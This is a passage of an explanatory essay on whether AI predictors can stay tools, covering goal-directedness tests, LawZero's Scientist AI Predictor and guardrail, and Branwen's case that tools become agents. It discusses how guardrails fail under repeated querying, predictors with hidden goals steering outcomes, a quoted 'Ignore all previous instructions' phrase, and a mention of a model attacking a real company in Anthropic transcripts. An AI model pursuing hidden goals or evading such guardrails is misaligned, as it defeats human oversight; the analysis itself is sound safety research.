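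A thermostat fails this test too. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Likewise, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen generally fails, while the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues concluded that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

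Language models complicate this, because a person can tell them about a change. Suppose a new tool description explains that `buy` now only reserves a seat and that `confirm` pays for it. A competent booking loop will add the second step, even though its weights are frozen. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because we adapt when someone explains a change to us in words. It would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard by arguing that only the prompt has changed, not the rule that maps prompts to outputs.

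Anthropic's edited transcripts come close to an experiment of this kind. In them, the operator's permission affected whether Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, but proof that the company was real had little effect. This is more useful to know than whether the model counts as an agent.

The test also separates pretraining from reward training. Pretraining would have produced the same predictor even if its forecasts had affected readers differently, but a model rewarded for completed bookings would have turned out differently if other actions had led to bookings.

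### Three matters of degree

LawZero's definition combines several ingredients. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe three "pillars" of agency:

- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it.
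- **Intelligence** is skill at acquiring and using knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning.

A system is agentic to the extent that it has a lot of all three properties: intelligence, preferences and affordances. Removing any one should greatly reduce the risk. A brilliant system with strong preferences can't affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances has no reason to use them in any particular way if it has no preferences.

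The definition sets a very low threshold for a preference. A classifier trained only to match its data has no preference, but it gains one if its designers count errors on one class double. By that standard, a smoke alarm designed to risk false alarms rather than miss fires is slightly goal-directed. This is not a problem, since the definition is about degrees, but it means that almost nothing people build on purpose is "not goal-directed at all."

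Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained to match human text is not goal-directed relative to that text. They say developers can easily make it goal-directed through a harness, instruction training or reinforcement learning. Even a prompt that sets up a goal can do this, because the model then imitates people, who are agents. LawZero therefore holds that a system's goal-directedness can come from outside the model's weights.

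### Measuring language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate trying from being able. A weak model that does its best may fail, and a strong one may succeed without much effort. They therefore compared a model's average result R with the result R* it would get by making full use of its abilities, and with the result R₀ of acting at random:

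goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

If random choices would earn 40 points, full effort would earn 80, and the model earns 70, it scores 0.75. To estimate the full-effort score, R*, the researchers tested each skill separately and simulated how a model with those skills would do if it used them fully.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on simple tasks with up to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements were off by about 10%, but it could repeat them as often as it liked and average the results. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then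 built a poor tower from single measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring it to a full score.

Those models are long out of date, and the scores cover only goals given in the prompt. A model could score low because it was pursuing something else that training had rewarded, such as short answers. A low score is also sometimes desirable. When cheating would help with a task, an honest model won't use all its abilities, so a developer who trained for a score of 1 might teach the model to cheat.

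Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate small grids. When it needed a key to unlock a door, it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. These results mostly fit Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's expectation that a language agent would collect only the keys it needed.

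The network's internal activity let the researchers recover a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. Its actions broadly fitted its internal map, so some of its mistakes seem to come from an inaccurate picture of the grid. Behaviour alone would not have revealed this.

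Persistence is another common measure, and it is easy to confuse with success. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models could drop their current goal when a better one was available. On a scale where higher scores mean more reluctance to switch, humans averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. GPT-5 still completed slightly fewer goals than humans did, 36.7 compared with 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs, so its persistence was, in theory, infinite. This could reflect dedication to the goal or a failure to notice the alternatives.

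Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, wandering at random is a perfect strategy for getting there. Goals can also be described at any level of detail, and behaviour rarely shows whether a player wants to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. With two mice, each mouse's best move may depend on its guess about the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The black hole objection is a technical problem, which MacDermott and colleagues may already have solved by giving a score of zero to goals a system can't influence. The objection about detail is harder to answer, because someone has to choose the list of candidate goals before using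 any of these measures.

### Five systems, one model

The tests are easier to tell apart when they are applied to the same systems. Suppose the five systems below all use the same pretrained weights. This is realistic enough, since ReAct used only prompting to run a model in a loop.

The bare predictor continues a text about trains. In the second system, the predictor writes a script that finds and buys the cheapest seat, and the traveller decides to run it. The fixed loop books the train to Lyon with a search tool and a payment tool. The recursive language model (RLM) counts missed connections in 20,000 messages by writing code that calls the model, and it has no other tools. The self-programmed system books the train with the same tools as the fixed loop, but its own completions determine when the model runs again and what it reads.

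| System | Who acts (Karnofsky) | Does a goal predict it best (Orseau)? | Would it adapt to changed effects (Kenton)? | Affordances; goal-directedness (LawZero) | NIST's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare predictor | nobody, or a reader: tool | no single goal across prompts | no | almost none; low | does not fit |
| Person runs its code | the person: tool | script: borderline | script: no; person: yes | whatever the person's account allows; low in the script | does not fit |
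| Fixed agent loop | the harness: agent | yes, the traveller's request | yes, if it learns of the change | search and payment; moderate | fits |
| RLM | a reader, outside the session: tool | yes, answering the question | yes, inside its session | code and model calls; moderate | does not fit |
| Self-programmed execution | the program: agent | yes, while its prompts keep the request | yes, and it can change its own loop | search, payment and its own prompts; moderate | fits |

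These verdicts are matters of judgement. The table leaves out intelligence because the weights are the same throughout. Organising many calls can still make the whole system more capable, as the RLM's scores on long texts showed.

The tests give the most conflicting results for the RLM. It is a tool to the railway manager, who receives a number from it, but it runs an agent loop inside its session. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether "world" in the definition means the session or the railway. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, in their method, which variables count as decisions or goals likewise depends on which variables the modeller includes. If someone gives the session internet access, the manager's RLM counts as an agent in every column, even though the model itself has not changed.

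The traveller who runs the code reviews the script once beforehand, so the predictor is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. But nobody reviews the script's orders as it places them, which seems to make the script an electronic agent under the E-SIGN Act. This difference in timing hardly matters if the script buys one ticket and stops, but it matters more if the script runs every morning for a year, because the one review then has to cover 365 purchases.

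Whether the bare predictor passes the goal test depends on how much of its output we look at. Given the diary of a habitual fare dodger, it writes entries that are easiest to predict from the fare dodger's wishes, and given an inspector's diary, it writes entries that fit the opposite wishes. A single completion is therefore best described by a goal, but the predictor's behavior over many prompts is best described as continuing the text.

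All the tests give the same result for the fixed loop and the self-programmed system, so they miss a difference that matters for safety, which is that only the self-programmed system can drop the traveller's request. An observer who watched for long enough would see that the goal had become less useful for predicting what the system does, but by then the system might have bought something else.

### Model, harness or whole

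Several of these disagreements come from judging different units. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness can matter. They gave language agents tasks such as collecting a set number of distinct files, and an outside program checked whether the agent had finished. Agents often submitted duplicates or stopped early. The controller is the part of the harness that decides whether to continue. On one kind of task, ordinary controllers completed nothing, while a controller that kept a list of the outstanding work completed 25% to 50% in the same settings.

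If persistence is part of agency, much of the agency was in the list. Testing only the model would have missed it, as would testing only the harness, which is a simple program that counts files.

Judging the whole system raises a different problem, because it is not obvious where the system ends. Kenton and colleagues show that when a human and a robot share one goal, their algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent, which they treat as a fault to fix. But the traveller who took the 9:30 on a chatbot's advice acted much like half of a single agent, as would a user who always obeyed Armstrong's planner, and a test that examines only the software would miss both cases.

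For safety, it makes most sense to assess everything that can act before a person next makes a real decision. For the fixed loop, that is the model, the harness and the tools. For the traveller's script, it is the script and the bank account it can use, but not the model that wrote it.

### A sharp line, a sliding scale or no line

Someone deciding whether a system needs an agent's precautions (a sandbox, spending limits, logs, a way to stop it) could take one of three views of the distinction between tool and agent.

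If the line between tool and agent is sharp, a system needs the precautions only if no person reviews its actions. Laws and permission settings require yes-or-no answers, so something like this view will always be in use. But a company could have a bored employee approve every action without checking it and still call the system a tool. The manager's RLM would get no precautions either, although it could still run up a large bill through its own calls.

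If agency is a matter of degree, as LawZero believes, precautions should increase with a system's score. Lassiter and Bent's framework has five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Five scores are more informative than one, but somebody has to combine them. The method matters even with LawZero's three pillars. If a system scores 0.9 for intelligence, 0.9 for goal-directedness and 0.1 for affordances, the average of 0.63 sounds alarming, while the product of 0.08 sounds safe. LawZero's argument that removing one pillar greatly reduces the risk is a reason to use the product. But affordances are the easiest of the three to change, since one permission setting can add them in a second, so it would be wiser to score the affordances a system could easily get than those it has today.

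About nine years after Karnofsky's proposal, Gwern Branwen called the line between tool AIs and agent AIs very slippery and unprincipled. Branwen compared agency to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any possible program, which designers often give to simple systems by accident. On this view, any system of interesting intelligence is an agent by default, and preventing that takes work. But Turing-completeness has an exact definition, so the comparison supports the claim that systems cross the line easily more strongly than the claim that there is no line. RLMs are a good example of how easily systems cross it, because their designers only wanted to answer questions about long texts.

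Beard goes further in *Agency is not a natural kind*, rejecting the sliding scale as well as the sharp line. A natural kind, in Beard's sense, is a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests. It has either a clear boundary or a clear property that things possess to some extent. Beard models this view of agency on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, on which "is it the same person?" is really a question about other facts, such as memory and continuity. Similarly, "is it an agent?" summarises many facts about how a system makes decisions, and this summary works well for people but may mislead us about AI.

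Beard mainly worries that people who treat agency as a natural kind will assume that real agents maximise a utility function and that everything else is an imperfect version of such an agent. The usual argument for this is the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays for each swap and ends up with the original option and less money. Beard replies that this argument assumes an agent can rank every pair of options. A person might have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer, and can avoid exploitation by refusing any trade that isn't a clear improvement. This is also a problem for the formal tests. A booking system that doesn't rank a cheap slow train against an expensive fast one could be sensible and still fit no single utility function, so a measure based on fitting one might underrate the system's agency.

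One commenter on the post argued that a concept is natural enough if it is useful in science, and that agency meets that standard as well as many concepts in biology do. Beard agreed that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, which makes the title's claim weaker than it sounds. Another commenter pointed out that companies will make money from strongly goal-driven AI, so safety researchers have to plan for it whatever they think of the word "agency". That seems right, and Beard largely accepts it.

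Beard's view is the most useful of the three for deciding on precautions, because it focuses on the facts that the word "agent" summarises. Beard recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. They could do that without settling whether uranium has goals. Similarly, the manager's RLM needs a cap on its calls and a session with no internet access, whether or not it is an agent. The traveller's script needs a spending limit and someone to read it. Both booking systems need limits on payments, and the self-programmed one also needs a copy of the request that it can't delete. The bare predictor needs none of these until somebody connects its output to a shell.

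## Can a predictor be kept a tool?

A predictor stays a tool only if training doesn't give it goals and nobody connects its answers to something that acts on them. LawZero has published the most detailed plan for training a predictor so that it doesn't acquire goals. Whether people will connect it to something that acts depends mostly on what they would gain by doing so.

### Scientist AI

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI, a system with a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It was meant to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. The paper's argument contained no equations. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the proposal to one component, the Predictor, and proved a theorem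 about it.

The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns one number, Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but for which word comes next. It may give "flat" a high probability as the next word of a flat-Earth pamphlet, but that isn't an estimate of the probability that the Earth is flat.

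Training aims at what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a fixed collection of n records, and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before anyone looks at the records. The prior favours simple theories. No computer can work out the posterior exactly, so a neural network approximates it. Another component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements relevant to the question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor rates each statement, and the system can average over several sets of statements to improve its answer.

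A single probability is very safe by Veedrac's test of how much an answer can contain, but a long series of them is less safe. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 yes-or-no answers, so a program could extract a 1,000-token script with about 17,000 questions.

### Facts and reported claims

Before training, software sorts the raw text into two kinds of records, a step LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of executed code become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that someone said something, with the source and date.

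Suppose a passenger posts that the 7:04 to Lyon is never full. A language model trained on the post learns to write sentences like it. The Predictor would instead receive the record "a passenger wrote on 3 May that the 7:04 is never full", which is true even if the train sells out daily. Training then requires the Predictor to explain the post. The candidate explanations must include that the claim is correct, and might also include that the passenger travels only on Sundays or exaggerates. If the railway's sales log shows a full train every weekday, a thousand more such posts would teach the Predictor something about passengers but very little about the train.

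The same step is meant to stop the Predictor from picking up human drives. Threats, pleas and schemes enter the data as things that people wrote, so the Predictor has to explain them and isn't rewarded for producing more. LawZero expects common tricks against chatbots to fail for a similar reason, since the Predictor would receive "Ignore all previous instructions" as the fact that somebody typed those words.

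The idea is attractive but has a large gap, because Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Outside mathematics and the sciences, hardly any text qualifies as fact, so the Predictor would have to apply what it learned about truth from measurements and proofs to questions about history or people's intentions. Bengio and colleagues treat this generalization as an assumption to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they are about what is true or what someone would say. Their design also prevents LawZero from starting with an existing language model. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, a version at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million.

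### Training without a stake in the outcome

An accurate predictor might still steer the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to predict Brazil's results. The player can be right every time by predicting a loss and then throwing the match.

The remedy is consequence-invariance, which means that no step of training may reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rule also prevents developers from choosing among saved versions by checking how their forecasts turned out after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because those effects are facts about the world like any others. If people later observe such effects, they can add them as ordinary records to the data for a new training run.

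Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a counter moves along a number line one step at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between ¼ and ¾ that the counter will step right, the counter steps right with exactly that probability. Every announcement in that range is therefore accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor makes. A predictor with the goal of getting the counter to +5 could push it there without ever being wrong.

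Now suppose that the left and right halves of the line are mirror images in every respect the prior covers. A consequence-invariant predictor must then treat mirrored positions in mirrored ways. Writing b(z) for its push to the right at position z, measured as Q(right | z) − ½, the condition is

b(−z) = −b(z)

To hold the counter at +5, the predictor would have to push right at both +3 and −3, which the condition forbids. The condition does allow it to hold the counter at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They require the training process to be symmetric, rather than each predictor it produces, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors. They concede that this symmetry is hard to certify from the outside.

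### The toxin question

The Predictor answers every query. A separate piece of code, the guardrail, then queries the Predictor about the consequences of releasing the answer, and uses the result to control whether the user sees it.

In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that carrying out steps X, Y and Z will yield at least five grams of a lethal toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%. The guardrail then compares the probability of a designated harm if the user sees that figure, which is 30%, with the probability if the user sees nothing. The increase is too large, so the user receives only the word "noprediction".

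The July paper measures the increase in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

added risk = logit(chance of harm if released) − logit(chance of harm if withheld)

The guardrail withholds the answer when the added risk reaches a threshold α. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm if the answer is withheld. If it were 1%, the added risk would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75, so releasing the 55% figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. If it were 29%, because the user was likely to succeed anyway, the added risk would be only 0.05, and most thresholds would allow the figure to be released. The rule limits how much the system adds to the risk of disaster, so it can release an answer in a situation that is already very dangerous.

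Withholding an answer can also reveal information. If the system answers "2%" for recipes that fail and withholds its answer for promising ones, a user who submits a hundred recipes learns which to try. Bengio and colleagues assume a setting in which withholding is the cautious choice, and say that other settings need separate analysis.

### The bound

Training involves chance, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. The theorem limits the probability of getting a bad one:

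Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues define the other terms by first grouping all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the honest posterior.

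- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If R_shell were one in a thousand, with the same C_bad, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing. The bound holds because, after training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and an average over bands can't exceed that.

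So everything rests on the assumptions:

- The training loss reaches zero only at the honest posterior.
- Training is consequence-invariant.
- The harm requires many coordinated errors, which keeps R_shell small.
- Training doesn't happen to concentrate on the dangerous predictors, which keeps C_bad moderate.
- Nobody has rigged the prior or the data.
- The honest posterior would itself be safe enough behind the guardrail, even after many individually acceptable answers have added up.
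- The code around the Predictor chooses what to release by explicit rules that people have audited.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R_shell might be tiny with the example of a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

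They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example's figure depends almost entirely on it. Suppose that one predictor in a hundred has learned that slow emotional pressure is harmless. That one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 1%. They acknowledge in the appendix that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors happen to coincide with changes that barely affect the training loss.

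Nobody can calculate either term directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by searching a narrow band and finding many dangerous predictors there, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim. The paper contains no experiments. Its most secure result is a weaker one that doesn't depend on C_bad. With enough computing power, an accurate Predictor approaches the honest posterior, and its guarded use becomes as safe as the posterior's. This result doesn't establish what might happen while the Predictor is still approaching the posterior.

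### Putting the Predictor in a loop

Tallinn's "master" program needs only a good forecaster, and the Predictor would be an excellent one. Let the traveller's utility be 1 for a seat to Lyon and 0 for no seat. The expected utility of an action a after history h is then the answer to a single question:

EU(a | h) = Q(seat to Lyon | h, do(a))

The notation do(a) means that the program performs the action a, rather than learning that somebody happened to perform it. A script that asks this question about every train, orders the best one and records the reply is an agent.

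Bengio doesn't dispute this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin brought up the criticism that such an oracle would be too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio agreed that asking which actions would achieve a goal is enough to "produce a policy", and said that LawZero intends to do this itself once the guardrail works. He added that his earlier presentations had put too much emphasis on the system not being an agent.

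LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, says that the theorem covers only one risk, hidden goals in the predictor itself. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. If a system has to search, use tools or act, Bengio and colleagues want its agency to come from ordinary code that people can audit.

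The design aims to remove two possible sources of an agent's goal, imitated characters and reward training. That would leave the instruction, and the harmful means that an innocent goal can lead to. An instruction in a ten-line script is easy to read and delete. A separate Predictor might also have helped against the biased reasoning in Anthropic's security incidents, because it would not have been trying to capture a flag when asked whether an action would touch a real company's computers.

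However, auditing the code won't reveal how a program will pursue its goal. A line that maximises the chance of lower oxygen levels would alarm anyone reading it, but a line that maximises the chance of a profit looks ordinary even if the program finds harmful ways to make one. Only the guardrail examines the actions the program finds, and it needs a description of the harm to avoid. Bengio and colleagues say that writing a description able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope a rough description will be enough, because it affects only the guardrail and never the training.

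A guardrail is also much more likely to fail against a program running in a loop than against a person asking a few questions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 500. If a program tries 1,000 harmful actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Bengio raised this problem in the interview, comparing it to jailbreaks. He proposes that the Predictor also estimate how far to trust each of its answers, so that the system can reject questions on which it is unreliable. That would help against errors the Predictor can flag as likely, but a search will also find wrong answers that it rates as reliable.

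### Without the guardrail

Someone who obtained the Predictor's weights could query it directly. The toxin query would return 55%, and the user could change X, Y and Z and ask again until the number stopped rising. The Predictor would not refuse, because it is deliberately designed to have no preference about how people use its answers. LawZero says the training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but does not produce "a saint" either.

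The Predictor could even serve as an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues point out that next-word probabilities can be recovered from an accurate Predictor by asking it which word comes next in a given text, and they present this as evidence that the design loses no ability. But a model that predicts the next word of a hacker's notes can imitate the hacker, and the ReAct experiments showed that letting such a model act takes little code. Although contextualization keeps this imitation out of factual answers, anyone could still get it by asking for it.

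Fornasiere and colleagues therefore say that access must be restricted. They are optimistic that a public version would need only two limits: users could ask only about facts, and they couldn't ask what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out these and other dangerous questions. These limits are part of the service rather than the Predictor, so they wouldn't stop anyone who had leaked weights. Bengio told Wiblin much the same, saying that people who want AI to replace humanity could "just remove the guardrail".

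### Forecasts that change the outcome

Many objections to oracles concern forecasts that affect what they describe. Suppose the 7:04 train has a 90% chance of filling up if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast of q lowers the chance to 0.9 − 0.6q because some travellers choose another train. The 2025 proposal suggested making predictions as if the AI didn't exist or had no effect on the world. The AI would then announce 90%, and the true chance would fall to 36%. This method removes the AI's incentive to steer the outcome, but its forecasts are wrong whenever people change their behaviour in response to them.

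The 2026 design asks what would happen if the system announced each possible figure, and looks for one that remains true after people hear it:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

The solution for the 7:04 is 56.25%, since 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. Training never rewards the Predictor for how the announcement turns out. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

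Some questions have several accurate answers. For example, a bank might fail with probability 0.95 if the forecast is above one half, because customers rush to withdraw their money, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Forecasts of 95% and 5% would then both be perfectly accurate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that we would like the oracle to pick the forecast that is better for humanity, but someone would then have to specify what "better" means, and people turned to oracles to avoid that problem. The post recommends oracles that ignore the effects of their forecasts when choosing among them.

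Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the surrounding code, which can follow a published rule such as preferring the less harmful forecast. The rule still determines whether the bank survives, so choosing it is a value judgment, but people can inspect the rule and argue about it. There may also be no forecast that remains accurate once announced. This would happen if customers did the opposite of what the forecast implied, so that the bank had a 10% chance of failing after a forecast of 50% or more and a 90% chance after a lower one. The code could then do no better than announce 50% and be wrong by 40 percentage points.

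Another objection is that a good enough predictor will turn out to be an agent. In the comments on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader complained that the post's examples started with an agent in a box, whereas real predictors come from fitting a model to past observations. The reply was that the best-fitting model is itself likely to be a consequentialist, a system that picks its outputs for their results, because such systems are so general. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would either show up in the Explainer's written reasons or have to keep making coordinated errors, which training penalises. They concede that beliefs the system can't put into words might go unnoticed.

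A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that a powerful system will form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world may act like persistent goals even if it has none. A Predictor that was always slightly too pessimistic about one bank would drive away that bank's customers, just as a Predictor that aimed to harm the bank would. The guardrail might not help, because it would rely on the same mistaken forecasts. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so a bias of this kind is a gap in the guarantee if it comes from too little data.

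### If it works

Suppose the system works as intended and somebody asks it for a cure for cancer. By Armstrong's reasoning, the most promising plan may be to build an agent and let it do the research. The Predictor wouldn't propose this itself, since it only rates statements that a person or another component proposes. But a component that proposes plans freely would eventually propose that one, and an honest Predictor would rate it highly if it were promising. Only the guardrail or a person could then reject the plan.

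A successful Scientist AI would also be very valuable to whoever controlled it. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the latter. He wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate one another, but no property of a predictor could bring about such an agreement.

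### Why tools want to be agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that even a safe and capable tool would lose out. One of its arguments is economic. By Amdahl's law, speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the remaining part comes to dominate the total time. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time and the machine becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

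1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If the person takes up half of the process's original time (h = 1/2), a machine a hundred times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster, and no machine can make it more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Branwen also argues that customers always wanted results rather than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route, for example, wants to get there without driving.

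YouTube is the essay's best example of a predictor being replaced by an agent. Its old recommendation system predicted the next video a user would watch. The company replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. LawZero wants to forbid exactly this training signal. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the new system could lead users "toward a different state".

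Branwen doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, was ever purely a tool. Google tests changes to Maps on its users, presumably to increase use, and drivers who follow its directions change the traffic that Maps then measures. Branwen calls Maps a possible "secret agent", with a reward based on advertising and a very large number of drivers who carry out its actions.

### Choosing what to learn

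Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data and computations learns more from the same resources. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the answer to some question changes from no to yes. If it receives answers for random points, it needs about a thousand of them to locate the change to within a thousandth, but if it picks the points itself, it can halve the interval each time and needs ten. In the notation Branwen cites, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

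AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human Go games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained. Programs trained only on human games can also respond badly to strategies so weak that no competent player tries them, because the game records contain no replies to those strategies.

Branwen offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to only answer. As Branwen notes, this holds only if the agent learns when to do that. The proof is also about ability, not safety.

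Much of the essay's evidence also involves "actions" that happen entirely inside the computer, such as concentrating on part of an input or computing for longer on a hard question. A predictor can do these things and remain a tool in Karnofsky's sense. LawZero's design even permits searches and other tool calls, as long as they reduce the error on the current question and nothing in training rewards their wider effects.

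Experiments are a harder case. If two theories fit all the past data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues write, the Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. An agent could run the experiment that separates them. According to the 2025 proposal, probabilities are enough to work out which experiment would be most informative, and people could then carry it out. That should give the same knowledge eventually, but more slowly, so this part of the argument about intelligence again reduces to Amdahl's law.

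### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, drew the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job with a limited budget and then stopping. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, without any one system pursuing a long-term goal. Branwen, in a reading list, summarises the economic claim as narrow tools winning despite the benefits of agency.

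The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Branwen quotes, that a modern economy has too many kinds of task for anyone to write special software for each, and that some tasks would change before the software was finished. Language models have weakened this objection to relying on narrow tools, in a way that neither side foresaw. One general model can fill thousands of narrow roles, each described in a prompt. For example, a recursive language model may prompt a model to count the missed connections in a hundred messages. That task is bounded, as Drexler wanted, but the model doing it is general.

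### What people bought

As of late 2026, Branwen's economic argument looks largely right. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect, sometimes without waiting for a request. According to the broadcaster CNA, Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Karnofsky had expected more caution, but these products reached customers well before anybody had a safety case of the kind LawZero is attempting.

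The length of the tasks matters too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. An owner who insisted on approving every step of a job that long would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

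METR's numbers are weaker evidence on whether agency makes a system more intelligent. Testing that would require comparing an agent with a predictor trained with the same resources, and nobody has built the predictor. The numbers don't refute Drexler either, since a 27-hour task with a checkable answer is still bounded. Dots are a clearer problem for Drexler's forecast, because an assistant with standing access to someone's email and money has no obvious point where its job is finished.

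Several participants in the old debate have moved away from the idea that an AI can simply be kept a tool. Karnofsky had mostly given up on the tool approach by 2016. Branwen thought the possibility that a tool might contain something like an agent was largely theoretical, until GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text. Bengio, the best-known advocate of non-agent AI, now plans to turn it into an agent because, as he told 80,000 Hours, the world is demanding agents.

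Bengio also thinks that Scientist AI might be more capable than today's models, since it would train on what is true. Wiblin was sceptical because he thought the companies would be investing in it if that were so. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The mathematics has been public since July, so the first reason no longer applies.

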